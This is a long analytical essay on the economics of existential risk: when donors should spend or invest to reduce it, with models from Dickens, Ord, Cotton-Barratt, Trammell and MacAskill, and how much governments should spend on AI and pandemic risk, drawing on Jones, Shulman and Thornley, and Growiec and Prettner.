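The first response is to set a limit on the length of the future. In Sozou's case the limit hardly matters, since the expected length is about 66 centuries with a limit of a billion years and 96 with a limit of a trillion. If the risk halves every century, however, the value of acting grows in proportion to the limit. Weitzman found the same problem in a model of climate change, where the expected loss was infinite because warming had no firm upper bound and the discount rate might be close to zero. He admitted that he had designed the model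 to produce this result, but warned that a cut-off only replaces infinity with an uncomfortably big number, whose size depends on a limit nobody can justify.

### What could support 10%, or one in a million?

Experience will not settle the question soon. In the earlier example of two worlds with constant risk, someone might start with a credence of one in a million that ours is the safe one. If survival were the only evidence, humanity would have to last about 52 centuries before that credence reached 10%. A world in a time of perils is even harder to identify, because it is exactly like a permanently dangerous one until the perils end.

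The evidence therefore has to concern the mechanisms. A credence of 10% does not require much confidence in any of them. Someone might reach it by thinking there is an even chance that people will build AI systems able to block almost every dangerous project, and a one-in-five chance that the protection would then last. Modest evidence for a decline would include successful trials of sensors on pathogens they were not designed to detect, treaties that held through several changes of government, and a long period in which new technologies brought fewer new dangers.

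The forecasts described earlier give only limited support. Even the experts who expected the danger from AI to pass put the risk in the following century at about 1%, a hundred times the level needed for the 160v result. A 10% credence that the risk will fall to 1% and stay there would bring the action's average value to only about 0.25v.

Putting the chance of a lasting decline in risk at one in a million would require far stronger evidence than doubts about each mechanism. That figure could be right if the decline required six separate developments, each with a one-in-ten chance and none making the others more likely. But the developments are probably connected, since AI systems able to enforce treaties could also help to stop pandemics and misaligned AI. Evidence that dangerous inventions will keep arriving and that every protective system eventually fails would greatly lower the estimate.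 To lower it to one in a million, people would also have to be almost certain that this evidence was right and that nobody would ever find a kind of protection they had overlooked.

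## Should money and work go to risk reduction now or later?

Someone who wants to reduce existential risk also has to decide when to do it. Invested money grows, and people may learn better ways to use it. But a catastrophe could come first, or the worst of the danger could pass before the donor acts. Even if most of the risk lies in the next few decades, acting now isn't always the best choice.

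### Thirty years of interest

Suppose a donor could spend a fund today and cut existential risk over the next 30 years by 1% in relative terms. If the donor instead invested the fund at 5% a year after inflation, it would be 4.3 times as large in 30 years. If researchers had also found methods twice as effective by then, the donor could cut the risk after that date by about 8.6%.

Let r be the risk during the 30 years, q the risk afterwards, and G the factor by which the fund's effect grows, which is 8.6 here. Humanity has to survive both periods to reach a long future, so waiting is better if

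(1 − r)·G·q > r·(1 − q)

The left side includes 1 − r because the donor can't spend the fund if a catastrophe comes first. The right side includes 1 − q because preventing an early catastrophe preserves a long future only if there is no later catastrophe. If the early risk is 10%, waiting is better unless the later risk is below about 1.3%.

Spending now is therefore not necessarily better, even if most of the risk comes early. In an earlier example, this century's risk was 20% and the hazard halved every decade, which puts nearly 18% in the first three decades and only 2.7% in the rest of the century. Waiting is still slightly better in that case, because spending now would be better only if the later risk were below 2.4%. If the hazard were constant, waiting would do about 21 times as much good as spending now.

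These results depend heavily on what the donor assumes about returns. With an early risk of 10%, changing one assumption at a time gives the following thresholds:

| Assumption | Spend now if the later risk is below |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1.3% |
| Methods do not improve | 2.5% |
| Investments earn 2% a year instead of 5% | 3.0% |
| Doubling the effect takes four times as much money | 2.6% |
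| Other people spend ten times as much by then | 11% |
| Protection bought now lasts 10 years instead of 30 | 0.4% |
| Protection bought now also cuts the later risk by 1% | 1.4% |

Spending by other people makes the biggest difference. That row is based on the assumption that each doubling of the world's total spending brings the same improvement, so an extra dollar does a tenth as much good when the total is ten times as large.

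Protection bought later may not last long either, and it can reduce only the risk that falls in the years it covers. Suppose the later risk is 10%, spread evenly over a thousand years, and the donor's later spending protects people for 50 of them. That spending can then reduce only about half a percentage point of risk, so the donor should spend now.

### Is risk reduction worth more once risk is low?

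In *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?*, Dickens (2020) argues for giving more weight to later risk. At a risk of 50% per century, humanity lasts two centuries on average. Halving the risk adds two centuries, and halving it again adds four more, so each halving is worth more than the last.

This applies to reductions that last forever. If people can change the risk in only one century at a time, a given relative reduction is worth the same at any constant level of risk, by the earlier formula f·v. Dickens notes in a footnote that this case also favours waiting, because invested money can buy a larger reduction later. If the risk is a constant 20% per century, a fund that could cut this century's risk by 0.1% would grow about 130-fold in a hundred years at 5% a year, and could then cut the next century's risk by 13%. Even after allowing for the 20% chance that nobody is left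 to spend the money, waiting gains about 105 times as much as spending it now.

By the same reasoning, the next century's donor should wait too. The reasoning stops applying only when the fund has grown so large that extra money buys little additional safety.

Dickens also thinks, with only about 60% confidence, that most present efforts will reduce risk for only a few decades, since treaties break down. Institutions that represent future generations might reduce risk for longer because they could keep working on the problem. He gives a one-in-three chance that extra work aimed explicitly at long-term risk is more cost-effective than extra work on short-term risk.

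In the discussion below the essay, Shulman objected to assuming a constant hazard. A risk of 50% per century gives humanity about one chance in 10^3000 of surviving a million years, and nobody has grounds to be that certain that humanity won't survive. Once people allow for other possibilities, most of the expected value comes from worlds where substantial danger gives way to lasting safety. In those worlds, a patient donor may find little risk left to reduce.

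Shulman then supposed that the risk is one in six this century and one in six for all later time. Cutting either risk by the same fraction raises the chance of survival by the same amount, so Dickens's reason for preferring to reduce the later risk no longer applies. Shulman calculated that preventing a catastrophe this century is worth between a sixth and a third less than preventing one later, because another catastrophe could still follow, but he considered this difference too small to decide the matter. A catastrophe this century would also destroy any money people had saved or institutions they had built for later.

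This is a good answer to the claim that late reductions are inherently much more valuable, but it does not fully answer the argument from interest. If the two risks are equal and the fund's effect grows 8.6-fold, waiting does 8.6 times as much good, provided that the later risk still responds to spending, which it may not. Shulman notes that part of the later risk in Ord's estimates comes from the possibility that advanced AI arrives after this century. If AI arrives sooner and people survive it, they will already have passed that danger and will probably have better means of preventing others.

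Dickens accepted that if the risk were one in six this century and one in six afterwards, reducing this century's risk would almost certainly be more cost-effective. He suggested that long-term institutions could be the better choice if the risk were 10% this century and 90% afterwards, but he did not think those figures likely. He also agreed with a reader that halving a very small risk may be harder than halving a large one. If so, a fall in risk would favour acting early, because later there would be less risk left and each part of it would be harder to prevent.

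Another participant suggested that each generation should deal with the risks that only it can influence and leave the rest to its successors. Dickens thought that people who don't know how to reduce long-term risk should invest for successors who might. The other participant replied that there will be no successors if people neglect the risks that come first.

### Which work should come first?

Donors can save money, but nobody can save an hour of work. People can, however, choose to train, recruit or plan before they work on a particular danger. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group, Ord described five ways in which timing changes the value of work on existential risk:

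| Effect | Why timing matters | Favours work |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | People understand a danger better as it gets closer | Later |
| Course setting | Correcting a mistaken plan saves more effort if it happens sooner | Earlier |
| Self-improvement | People can use new skills for longer | Earlier |
| Growth | Money earns interest, and recruits find more recruits | Earlier |
| Serial depth | Some research has stages that people must complete in order | Earlier |

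Someone who spends a decade on AI safety might later learn that another danger was greater, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought research on a specific danger could easily be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while an early hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of future work. He therefore recommended putting more weight on planning, training and growth for a decade, then doing more direct research.

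He was least sure about serial depth. The business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years early. He also allowed for some early research, because a field needs results to show that a danger is real and to attract serious academics.

Ord's advice depended on the danger being far away. He thought there was quite plausibly more existential risk in the 22nd century than in the 21st, and cited a survey in which the median expert gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, then 26 years away. His own median for transformative AI, the kind that could take over the world, is now 2038, which is 12 years away. The definitions differ, but the expected date has hardly changed, while the time remaining has fallen by more than half. By Ord's reasoning, direct work should now take a larger share of the total.

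### Early arrival and late arrival

Choosing between now and later is harder because people don't know when they will face a danger. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that work on unlikely early dangers can be worth more than work on likelier late ones, because fewer people will have had time to work on the early ones.

His argument starts from a problem of unknown difficulty. Suppose solving it might take anything from one researcher-year to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 raises the chance of success by five percentage points, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000. Each extra researcher-year therefore does about ten times as much good in the first case. In general, the value of a little extra work is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work that people will do before they need the solution.

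Cotton-Barratt compares safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years ahead. If extra work now has no effect on how much other people do, the value of the first relative to the second is

(p_soon/p_later) × (n_soon/n_later) × (x_later/x_soon)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant present work would be to it, and x is the total work that will be done on it. He collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The median ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, so work on early arrival was worth about 3.3 times as much (0.22 × 1.5 × 10), even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

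A second model assumes that work attracts more work. If the total grows exponentially, someone who makes it 1% larger today leaves it 1% larger at every later date. This raises the chance of success by the same amount whenever the solution is needed, so late arrival no longer has the disadvantage of a crowded field. The value of new work depends instead on how much people have already done, since it takes less work to enlarge a small field by 1%. The median estimate was that early arrival had received a third as much past work as late arrival, which gives a ratio of 0.66 (0.22 × 3) and makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival.

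Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that work for late arrival should aim largely at attracting more people. That conclusion holds for the medians, but the estimates behind them were few and varied widely. Direct work on early arrival is worth about 0.12 times as much as work on late arrival using the lowest answer to every question, and 153 times as much using the highest.

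These inputs are out of date, because 11 of the 20 years have passed and AI safety has become a much larger field. If arrival before 2035 seemed as likely today as arrival in the following 50 years, and nothing else had changed, the two ratios would be 15 and 3. Those figures aren't current estimates either, because the other inputs have certainly changed.

Reducing a near-term risk can also take different work from reducing a later one, even when the danger is the same. EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives climate change as an example. Very large effects within a decade would probably come from unforeseen feedbacks, while accumulated emissions matter more for later damage. Preparing for the later damage, which is more likely, may therefore do little about the earlier kind.

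### Planning for a wide range of dates

In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, Ord argues that people should plan for many possible arrival dates for transformative AI instead of picking one. He gives an 80% probability that it will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now.

Ord thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that it will arrive within five years. A book that takes five years to write and have an effect therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be their best option about half the time once they account for early arrival. Projects that take this long include founding organisations, training students and starting new fields. Ord and MacAskill founded the charity pledge group Giving What We Can in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined.

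Ord recommends that governments and academics do more to prepare for early arrival, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be preparing for it too much. In his interview with Wiblin, he agreed that work for early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, but still favoured a balanced portfolio. Long projects that depend on present details could also become useless, because the leading companies, technologies and political order may be different by 2035.

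The same probabilities can be used to value a fund that is useful only before transformative AI arrives. At 5% interest, the fund grows by 28% in five years, which just makes up for the one-in-five chance that AI arrives before the money is spent (1.28 × 0.8 = 1.02). After 12 years it is 1.8 times as large but has only an even chance of being in time, so its expected value falls to 0.9 times its starting value. Waiting therefore has little effect over this period unless people learn much better ways to spend the money or the field becomes much more crowded.

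The same calculation probably overstates the case for waiting a century. The fund would be about 130 times as large and have a one-in-ten chance of still being in time, so its expected value would be 13 times the original. But all of that value would come from cases where AI took more than a century to arrive. Many other people would have worked on the problem by then, so each dollar would probably do much less good.

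### How fast should a safety fund spend?

Donors do not have to choose between spending everything and spending nothing. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculate the best spending rate for a single imaginary funder who controls all the money that the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk. The funder wants to maximise

∫ p(t)·Q(t)·e^(−dt) dt

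where p(t) is the probability density for artificial general intelligence arriving at time t, Q(t) is the chance that it then goes well, and d is a discount rate of 2% a year, mainly for other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

Each year the funder divides spending between safety research and influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Both kinds of spending have steeply diminishing returns. Doubling a year's spending on each makes research grow only 1.23 times as fast and influence only 1.15 times as fast. Influence also loses half its value in about 2.8 years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

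The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. The first efforts achieve little, the middle ones achieve a lot, and the last ones add little again. Cook and Corlouer found that the funder should spend roughly these shares of its capital each year from 2022 to 2030:

| Difficulty of making AI go well | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
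| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

The community was spending an estimated 3% a year at most. The best spending schedule raised the model's measure of success by about 2% to 39% compared with spending 4% a year forever, and the gains were largest when AI arrived early.

If the problem is hard, the funder should spend fastest when AI is close and slowest when it is far away. A small fund facing a hard problem starts on the flat lower part of the S-curve, where extra work hardly helps. If there is enough time, the fund can save until it can reach the steep part, but otherwise it has to use what it has.

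Cook and Corlouer assumed that $4 billion was available for AI risk, based on total wealth of $32.3 billion in the effective altruism community. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, so the figures went out of date when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed a few weeks after they published. In their test, halving the money lowered the discounted probability of success from about 32% to 22%. Funders with less money also have more reason to save until they can reach the steep part of the curve.

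The arrival dates also need adjusting. In 2022, a 2030 median was eight years away and a 2040 median was 18. Ord's date of 2038 is 12 years away today, between those two cases. With medium difficulty, that suggests a rate between 12% and 30% a year if the other inputs still hold.

The model has about 40 inputs, though, and Cook reports spending at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". It leaves out safety research that other people pay for, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. It also gives no value to money left over after artificial general intelligence arrives. The high spending rates therefore result partly from assuming that this transition is the only danger worth saving for. A donor who expected serious risks afterwards would want to save some money for them.

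### Patient philanthropy

The case for waiting much longer comes largely from the economist Philip Trammell, who co-wrote *Existential Risk and Growth*. Most people prefer benefits now to later and will pay interest to get them sooner. Someone who cares equally about people at all times can earn that interest without minding the wait. In an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*, Trammell argues that the interest, together with what donors will learn, can outweigh the dangers of waiting, such as financial losses or a change in the values of those who control the fund.

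Other funders can strengthen the case for waiting. Suppose an impatient government wants total spending on pandemic protection to reach $100 million this year, regardless of who pays. If a patient donor contributes $10 million, the government contributes only $90 million and protection doesn't improve. If the donor instead invests the money at 5% for ten years, there will be about $16 million to spend, perhaps when the government is doing less.

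Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, studies this situation as a game between funders who differ in patience. In the simplest versions, the more patient funders spend nothing early on and the less patient ones spend nothing later. An earlier abstract describes patient funders investing all their money for long periods.

This reasoning is strongest where impatient funders already pay for the best opportunities. It is weaker for a danger that everyone neglects, because a donor who steps in does not displace other funders. It is also hard to apply to existential risk without knowing how the cost of reducing that risk by a given amount will change over time. The forum post *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* acknowledges that there is no simple model or empirical finding on this.

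### Is this the most influential time?

A donor should spend now and forgo the interest if present opportunities are good enough. MacAskill calls one time more influential than another if a unit of resources spent directly at that time, instead of invested, can do more expected good. At 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so the present would have to be extraordinarily influential to justify spending everything now. In his 2019 blog post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill had the impression that many people who prioritise the far future thought it more than 30% likely that we live in such a time.

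MacAskill thinks this is far too high. If a trillion trillion people are yet to come, the starting probability that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. Even if only a hundred trillion are yet to come, it is one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence that favoured the hypothesis by a factor of about ten million, whereas a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a factor of about three. He thinks it more likely that people have made a mistake in their reasoning than that such a surprising conclusion is true.

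He also argues from history that an educated European in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future would have done better to leave money to people today, who know about more dangers and hold better moral views. If knowledge keeps improving, people today should likewise leave money to their successors. In his example, if you have a 60% chance of choosing the right use for a resource and a later person has an 80% chance, passing it on raises the expected value from 0.6 to 0.8. Someone should still spend the money at some point, because learning will eventually slow down and each delay leaves less of the future to influence.

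Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that people who call this the most important time usually mean that humanity's survival is in doubt. The first argument instead relies on MacAskill's version of the hypothesis, which assumes that humanity will survive and have an enormous number of descendants. If we knew that, preventing extinction would not be urgent.

If the size of the future is uncertain, the starting probability of being among the million most influential people depends on the average of 1/N, where N is the number of people in millions, and not on 1 divided by the average of N. A small chance of a short future can dominate that average. In Mogensen's example, a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people alive are the last makes the probability at least about one in 77,000, which is 13 orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion. This is still small,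 but ordinary evidence could raise it enough to be taken seriously.

Mogensen also finds the argument from history unclear because it depends on distinguishing direct spending from investment. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to count founding a religion that shapes later values as direct spending. Past people influenced everything that present people can do, so they seem less influential than present people only if we exclude these indirect effects.

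Ord objected to MacAskill's very low starting probability and proposed setting it with a Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when information is scarce. MacAskill answered that the result would depend heavily on which people one counts, and that the method would have predicted that the most influential people were very likely in the past. He prefers to treat the special features of early times as evidence. For example, civilisation still occupies a single planet, and the economy is growing at a rate it cannot sustain for 10,000 years. He accepts that these features make the present unusually influential, but thinks they apply about as well to the next few centuries.

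For a donor who could instead invest for 30 years at 5% a year, spending now is better if a dollar does at least 4.3 times as much good today as it would then, after allowing for the chance that the invested money never gets used. A sharp fall in risk could produce a difference that large. The donor doesn't need to know whether this is the most influential time ever.

Even in a time of perils, investing money for two centuries might do more good than spending it on risk reduction now. Suppose that the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%. A fund could cut this century's risk by a millionth of its level, or it could grow 17,000-fold over the two centuries and then cut the third century's risk by about 1.7% of its level. Waiting would do about seven times as much good, despite the 2,000-fold fall in risk and a 36% chance that humanity is gone before the money can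 be spent.

That result assumes that a fund 17,000 times as large is 17,000 times as effective. MacAskill notes that if investments grow one percentage point faster than the world economy, the fund's share of that economy rises only sevenfold in 200 years. The fund's effect may depend on that share, because later donors would also be far richer and would already have taken the cheap opportunities. In that case the answer reverses, even with the same pattern of risk, and spending now does about 340 times as much good as waiting.

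## How much should a society spend on reducing existential risk?

Economists say a donor or government should keep spending on reducing existential risk until the last dollar buys a reduction worth exactly one dollar. Applying this rule requires knowing what a reduction in risk is worth and how much each extra dollar reduces the risk. There are reasonable estimates of what a reduction is worth, at least for people alive today. Most of the disagreement about the right budget arises because nobody has good estimates of how much each extra dollar reduces the risk.

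### From the value of a life to a budget

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. US agencies use roughly this figure to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. They infer it mainly from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs.

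At $10 million per statistical life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than US gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is about $85,000 a year. But $100,000 is only the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk. The right budget depends on what spending achieves, as in this invented example:

| Spending per person | Risk of death it removes | Value of the reduction |
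|---|---|---|
| First $1,000 | 0.4 points | $40,000 |
| Second $1,000 | 0.1 points | $10,000 |
| Third $1,000 | 0.02 points | $2,000 |
| Fourth $1,000 | 0.005 points | $500 |

This society should spend $3,000 per person. A fourth $1,000 would bring less than $1,000 in benefits, even though the full $4,000 would bring $52,500. If the first $1,000 reduced the risk by only 0.005 points, and later spending did no better, the society should spend nothing, although people would still pay $100,000 to eliminate the risk.

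### Jones's estimate for AI

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies the rule to advanced AI. Jones starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones uses the response to COVID-19 to show how much people will give up to avoid dying, without claiming that the response was the right size.

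In his model, a person with income y spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. A single extinction risk, δ(x), arrives at the end of the period. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V

where V is the value of the life that follows and β discounts it. The best choice satisfies

u′(c) = −δ′(x)·β·V

The left side is the welfare lost by giving up the last dollar of consumption. The right side is the extra chance of survival that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of survival. The main version places no value on future generations.

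Jones's baseline is a 1% risk that arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. Utility curvature is 2. He finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change from the baseline | Optimal share of GDP per year |
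|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

The best safety budget is largest when spending is moderately effective. When spending works badly, buying much safety isn't worth the money, and when it works very well, a little money removes most of the risk.

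The optimal amount to spend is zero if even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In Jones's calculations, this happens if the risk is only 0.1%, or if spending is one-fifth as effective as in the baseline. He also ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn values, including risks between 0% and 2%. The optimal share of GDP averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third.

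These shares look too high by Jones's own figures. He values removing the entire 1% risk at about 1.2 years' GDP, after discounting and allowing for people being ten years older when the danger arrives. Giving up 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years' GDP. It removes only a third of the risk, which is worth about 0.4 years' GDP, so the cost is about four times the benefit.

The reason seems to be that the formula in the March 2025 draft counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If all ten years of lost consumption are counted, the best budget in the baseline falls to zero, and it stays there until the risk passes about 2.4%. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year is optimal only if the risk is 10%. At the baseline risk, counting one future generation raises the best budget to about 5% of GDP.

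In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considers. That could still be true, but only if the risk is higher than his baseline, people give some weight to future generations, or protection is cheaper. Protection is very expensive in his baseline, where spending a whole year's GDP reduces the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point.

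### The case for government spending

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assume that protection is much cheaper. They ask whether the US government should fund a particular set of measures if it counts only American lives.

They begin with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. Spread evenly, that is 1.85% per decade, so an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

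The result depends heavily on the assumption that risk is spread evenly over the century. If the hazard halved every decade and the century's total were still 17%, the first decade would carry a risk of about 8.9%, and removing a given fraction of that risk would be worth almost five times as much. Shulman and Thornley mention the opposite possibility, that the worst danger from AI and pandemics is more than a decade away.

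Their programme includes vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, better protective equipment, sewage monitoring for new pathogens, arms-control measures and research on AI safety. They put the total cost at about $320 billion over ten years and round it up to $400 billion. More than nine-tenths of the money would go towards reducing biological dangers. AI would get up to $10 billion, although they estimate that it accounts for more than half of the risk.

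They assume that the programme would lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, this lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points and saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive, still more than the programme's cost.

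Most of these choices are cautious. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The weakest part of the estimate is the assumed reduction of 0.1 points, a judgement that Shulman and Thornley call plausible but do not derive. On their cautious figures, the programme would break even if it removed about 0.06 points, or a thirtieth of the decade's risk.

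The case for the pandemic measures holds even if we ignore the risk of an unprecedented disaster. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad have occurred roughly once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, and Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to cost less than that.

The $400 billion is about 1.4% of one year's US GDP. In Jones's baseline, spending that much would lower each person's risk of death by about 0.005 percentage points, while Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction at least eleven times as large. This difference alone can change the conclusion from spending nothing to a strong case for spending. Both estimates could be roughly right if the first measures are cheap and effective and later ones are not.

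A programme can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole even if some of its parts fail, as the fourth $1,000 did in the earlier example. Shulman and Thornley therefore recommend that governments fund every measure whose own benefits exceed its costs. Some measures would pass only if countries shared the cost. On their cautious figures, a $1 trillion project that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost the United States more than the country would gain, but a group of countries could fund it together and each gain more than it paid.

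### What concern for future generations adds

A government that regarded the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad would go much further than ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends. It might build self-sufficient underground colonies, pay researchers to avoid slightly risky subjects, and cut pensions and medical care to fund it all. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject such a policy. They also think it would reduce existential risk only slightly more than a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, because cost-benefit analysis already justifies the best measures and each one makes the next less useful.

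They illustrate this with an engineered pathogen. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and sewage monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point.

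This argument works well for reductions that last a decade or a century, where each percentage point removed is worth the same. It is weaker for permanent reductions. Suppose a policy justified by ordinary cost-benefit analysis permanently lowered the risk from 20% to 1% per century, and a more ambitious policy permanently lowered it to 0.01%. The ordinary policy would achieve 19 of the roughly 20 percentage points. But in the simple value model, the future is worth 4v at 20% risk, 99v at 1% and 9,999v at 0.01%. For anyone who cares about the distant future, almost all the value therefore comes from the last percentage point.

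Shulman and Thornley do allow spending on later generations, to the extent that citizens want it. Their main example is refuges from which a small group could rebuild civilisation. These would save few of the people now alive, so they do poorly in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each for refuges, the government could justify spending up to $1.65 billion a year on them.

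People may come to value reducing existential risk more than they do now. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills almost everyone. The figure rose to 50% when researchers prompted respondents to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77% when respondents also supposed that future life would be much better than life today.

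### How curvature and discounting change the acceptable risk

The value of a statistical life describes how people trade money for safety at present incomes, so it is a poor guide to whether a society should accept a risk in return for becoming far richer. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner compare a safe world, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with one where AI raises growth to as much as 40% but might kill everyone immediately. They calculate the risk of extinction at which a planner would be indifferent between the two.

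The answer depends very strongly on gamma, the measure of utility curvature. The middle columns below show their results for 30% growth. The last column is a recalculation that puts the value of a year of life at four times annual consumption, as in the simulated Kuznets curve:

| Gamma | Discount rate 0.2% | Discount rate 3% | 3%, with a year of life worth four years' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
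| 1 | 88% | 45% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.28% | 21% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0012% | 11% |

The tolerated risk falls so steeply in the original results partly because welfare has a ceiling when gamma is above 1, and partly because the results place a very high value on life. Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life stops being worth living. With gamma at 1.5, people's welfare is already within half a percent of the ceiling, and a year of life is worth about 430 times what they consume in it. Jones values a life at $10 million, which is about four and a half times annual consumption for each remaining year. Using a value close to his raises the tolerated risk from 0.28% to about 21%, so the very low figures are weak evidence that a planner should refuse almost any risk.

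Greater patience can either raise or lower the immediate risk a planner accepts. When gamma is 1, it raises that risk because the benefits of fast growth keep increasing. *The Economics of p(doom)* presents this as the general result, but its tables show the reverse when gamma is 1.5 or 2 and growth is 30%. In those cases, slow growth also gets close to the ceiling eventually, so a patient planner has less reason to gamble on getting there sooner.

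If extinction is certain but delayed, a more patient planner requires a longer delay before accepting the AI. With gamma at 1.5 and growth at 30%, a planner who discounts at 3% a year accepts the AI only if extinction is at least 196 years away. At a discount rate of 1%, the minimum is 613 years.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with gamma at 1 and a discount rate of 3%, a planner would give up as much as 87.5% of consumption every year forever to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Consumption that grows at 30% a year makes up that loss in about seven years, so the figure is less extreme than it sounds. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But 87.5% is again the value of removing the risk completely, and their model doesn't describe how much risk a given amount of research would remove.

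*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) finds large benefits from halving all man-made catastrophic risk for a century, though they are smaller at higher discount rates. Like the estimates above, it covers only the benefits, so it cannot determine how much a society should spend.

### What governments and donors spend

Current spending is far below every nonzero budget described here, although the available figures are old. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the US spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and they think much of that spending does little against the worst threats. Their programme would cost about $40 billion a year, or 0.14% of US GDP. They put global spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, citing Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

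AI safety has grown a lot since then. If spending had risen tenfold to $1 billion a year, it would match the AI part of Shulman and Thornley's programme but still be less than 0.01% of US GDP. Jones's 1% would be about $280 billion a year for the United States alone.

Low total spending makes it more likely that cheap ways to reduce the risk are still available, but it does not prove that governments should spend more. The best evidence would come from measuring what the next few billion dollars achieve. Governments could do this without first deciding whether the final budget should be 0.1% of GDP or 10%.

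### When a falling risk allows a smaller budget

A declining risk can justify a smaller budget later only if the risk would stay low without the spending. Suppose a catastrophe in either of the next two decades would cost a society $10 trillion, and each $90 billion spent in a decade halves that decade's risk. Without spending, the risk in the first decade is 8%.

The first $90 billion removes four percentage points, worth $400 billion. The second is worth $200 billion and the third $100 billion, but a fourth would be worth only $50 billion. The society should therefore spend $270 billion in the first decade, which leaves a risk of 1%. What it should do next depends on what happens to the underlying danger:

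| Underlying danger | Second-decade risk without spending | Best second-decade budget | Risk with that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fades by itself | 1% | $0 | 1% |
| Stays the same | 8% | $270 billion | 1% |

In both cases people face a 1% risk per decade if they follow the best policy, so they can't tell from the low risk whether they can stop paying. If the danger has faded, they can cut the budget to zero and lose nothing. If it hasn't, the same cut saves $270 billion but returns the risk to 8%, at an expected cost of $700 billion.

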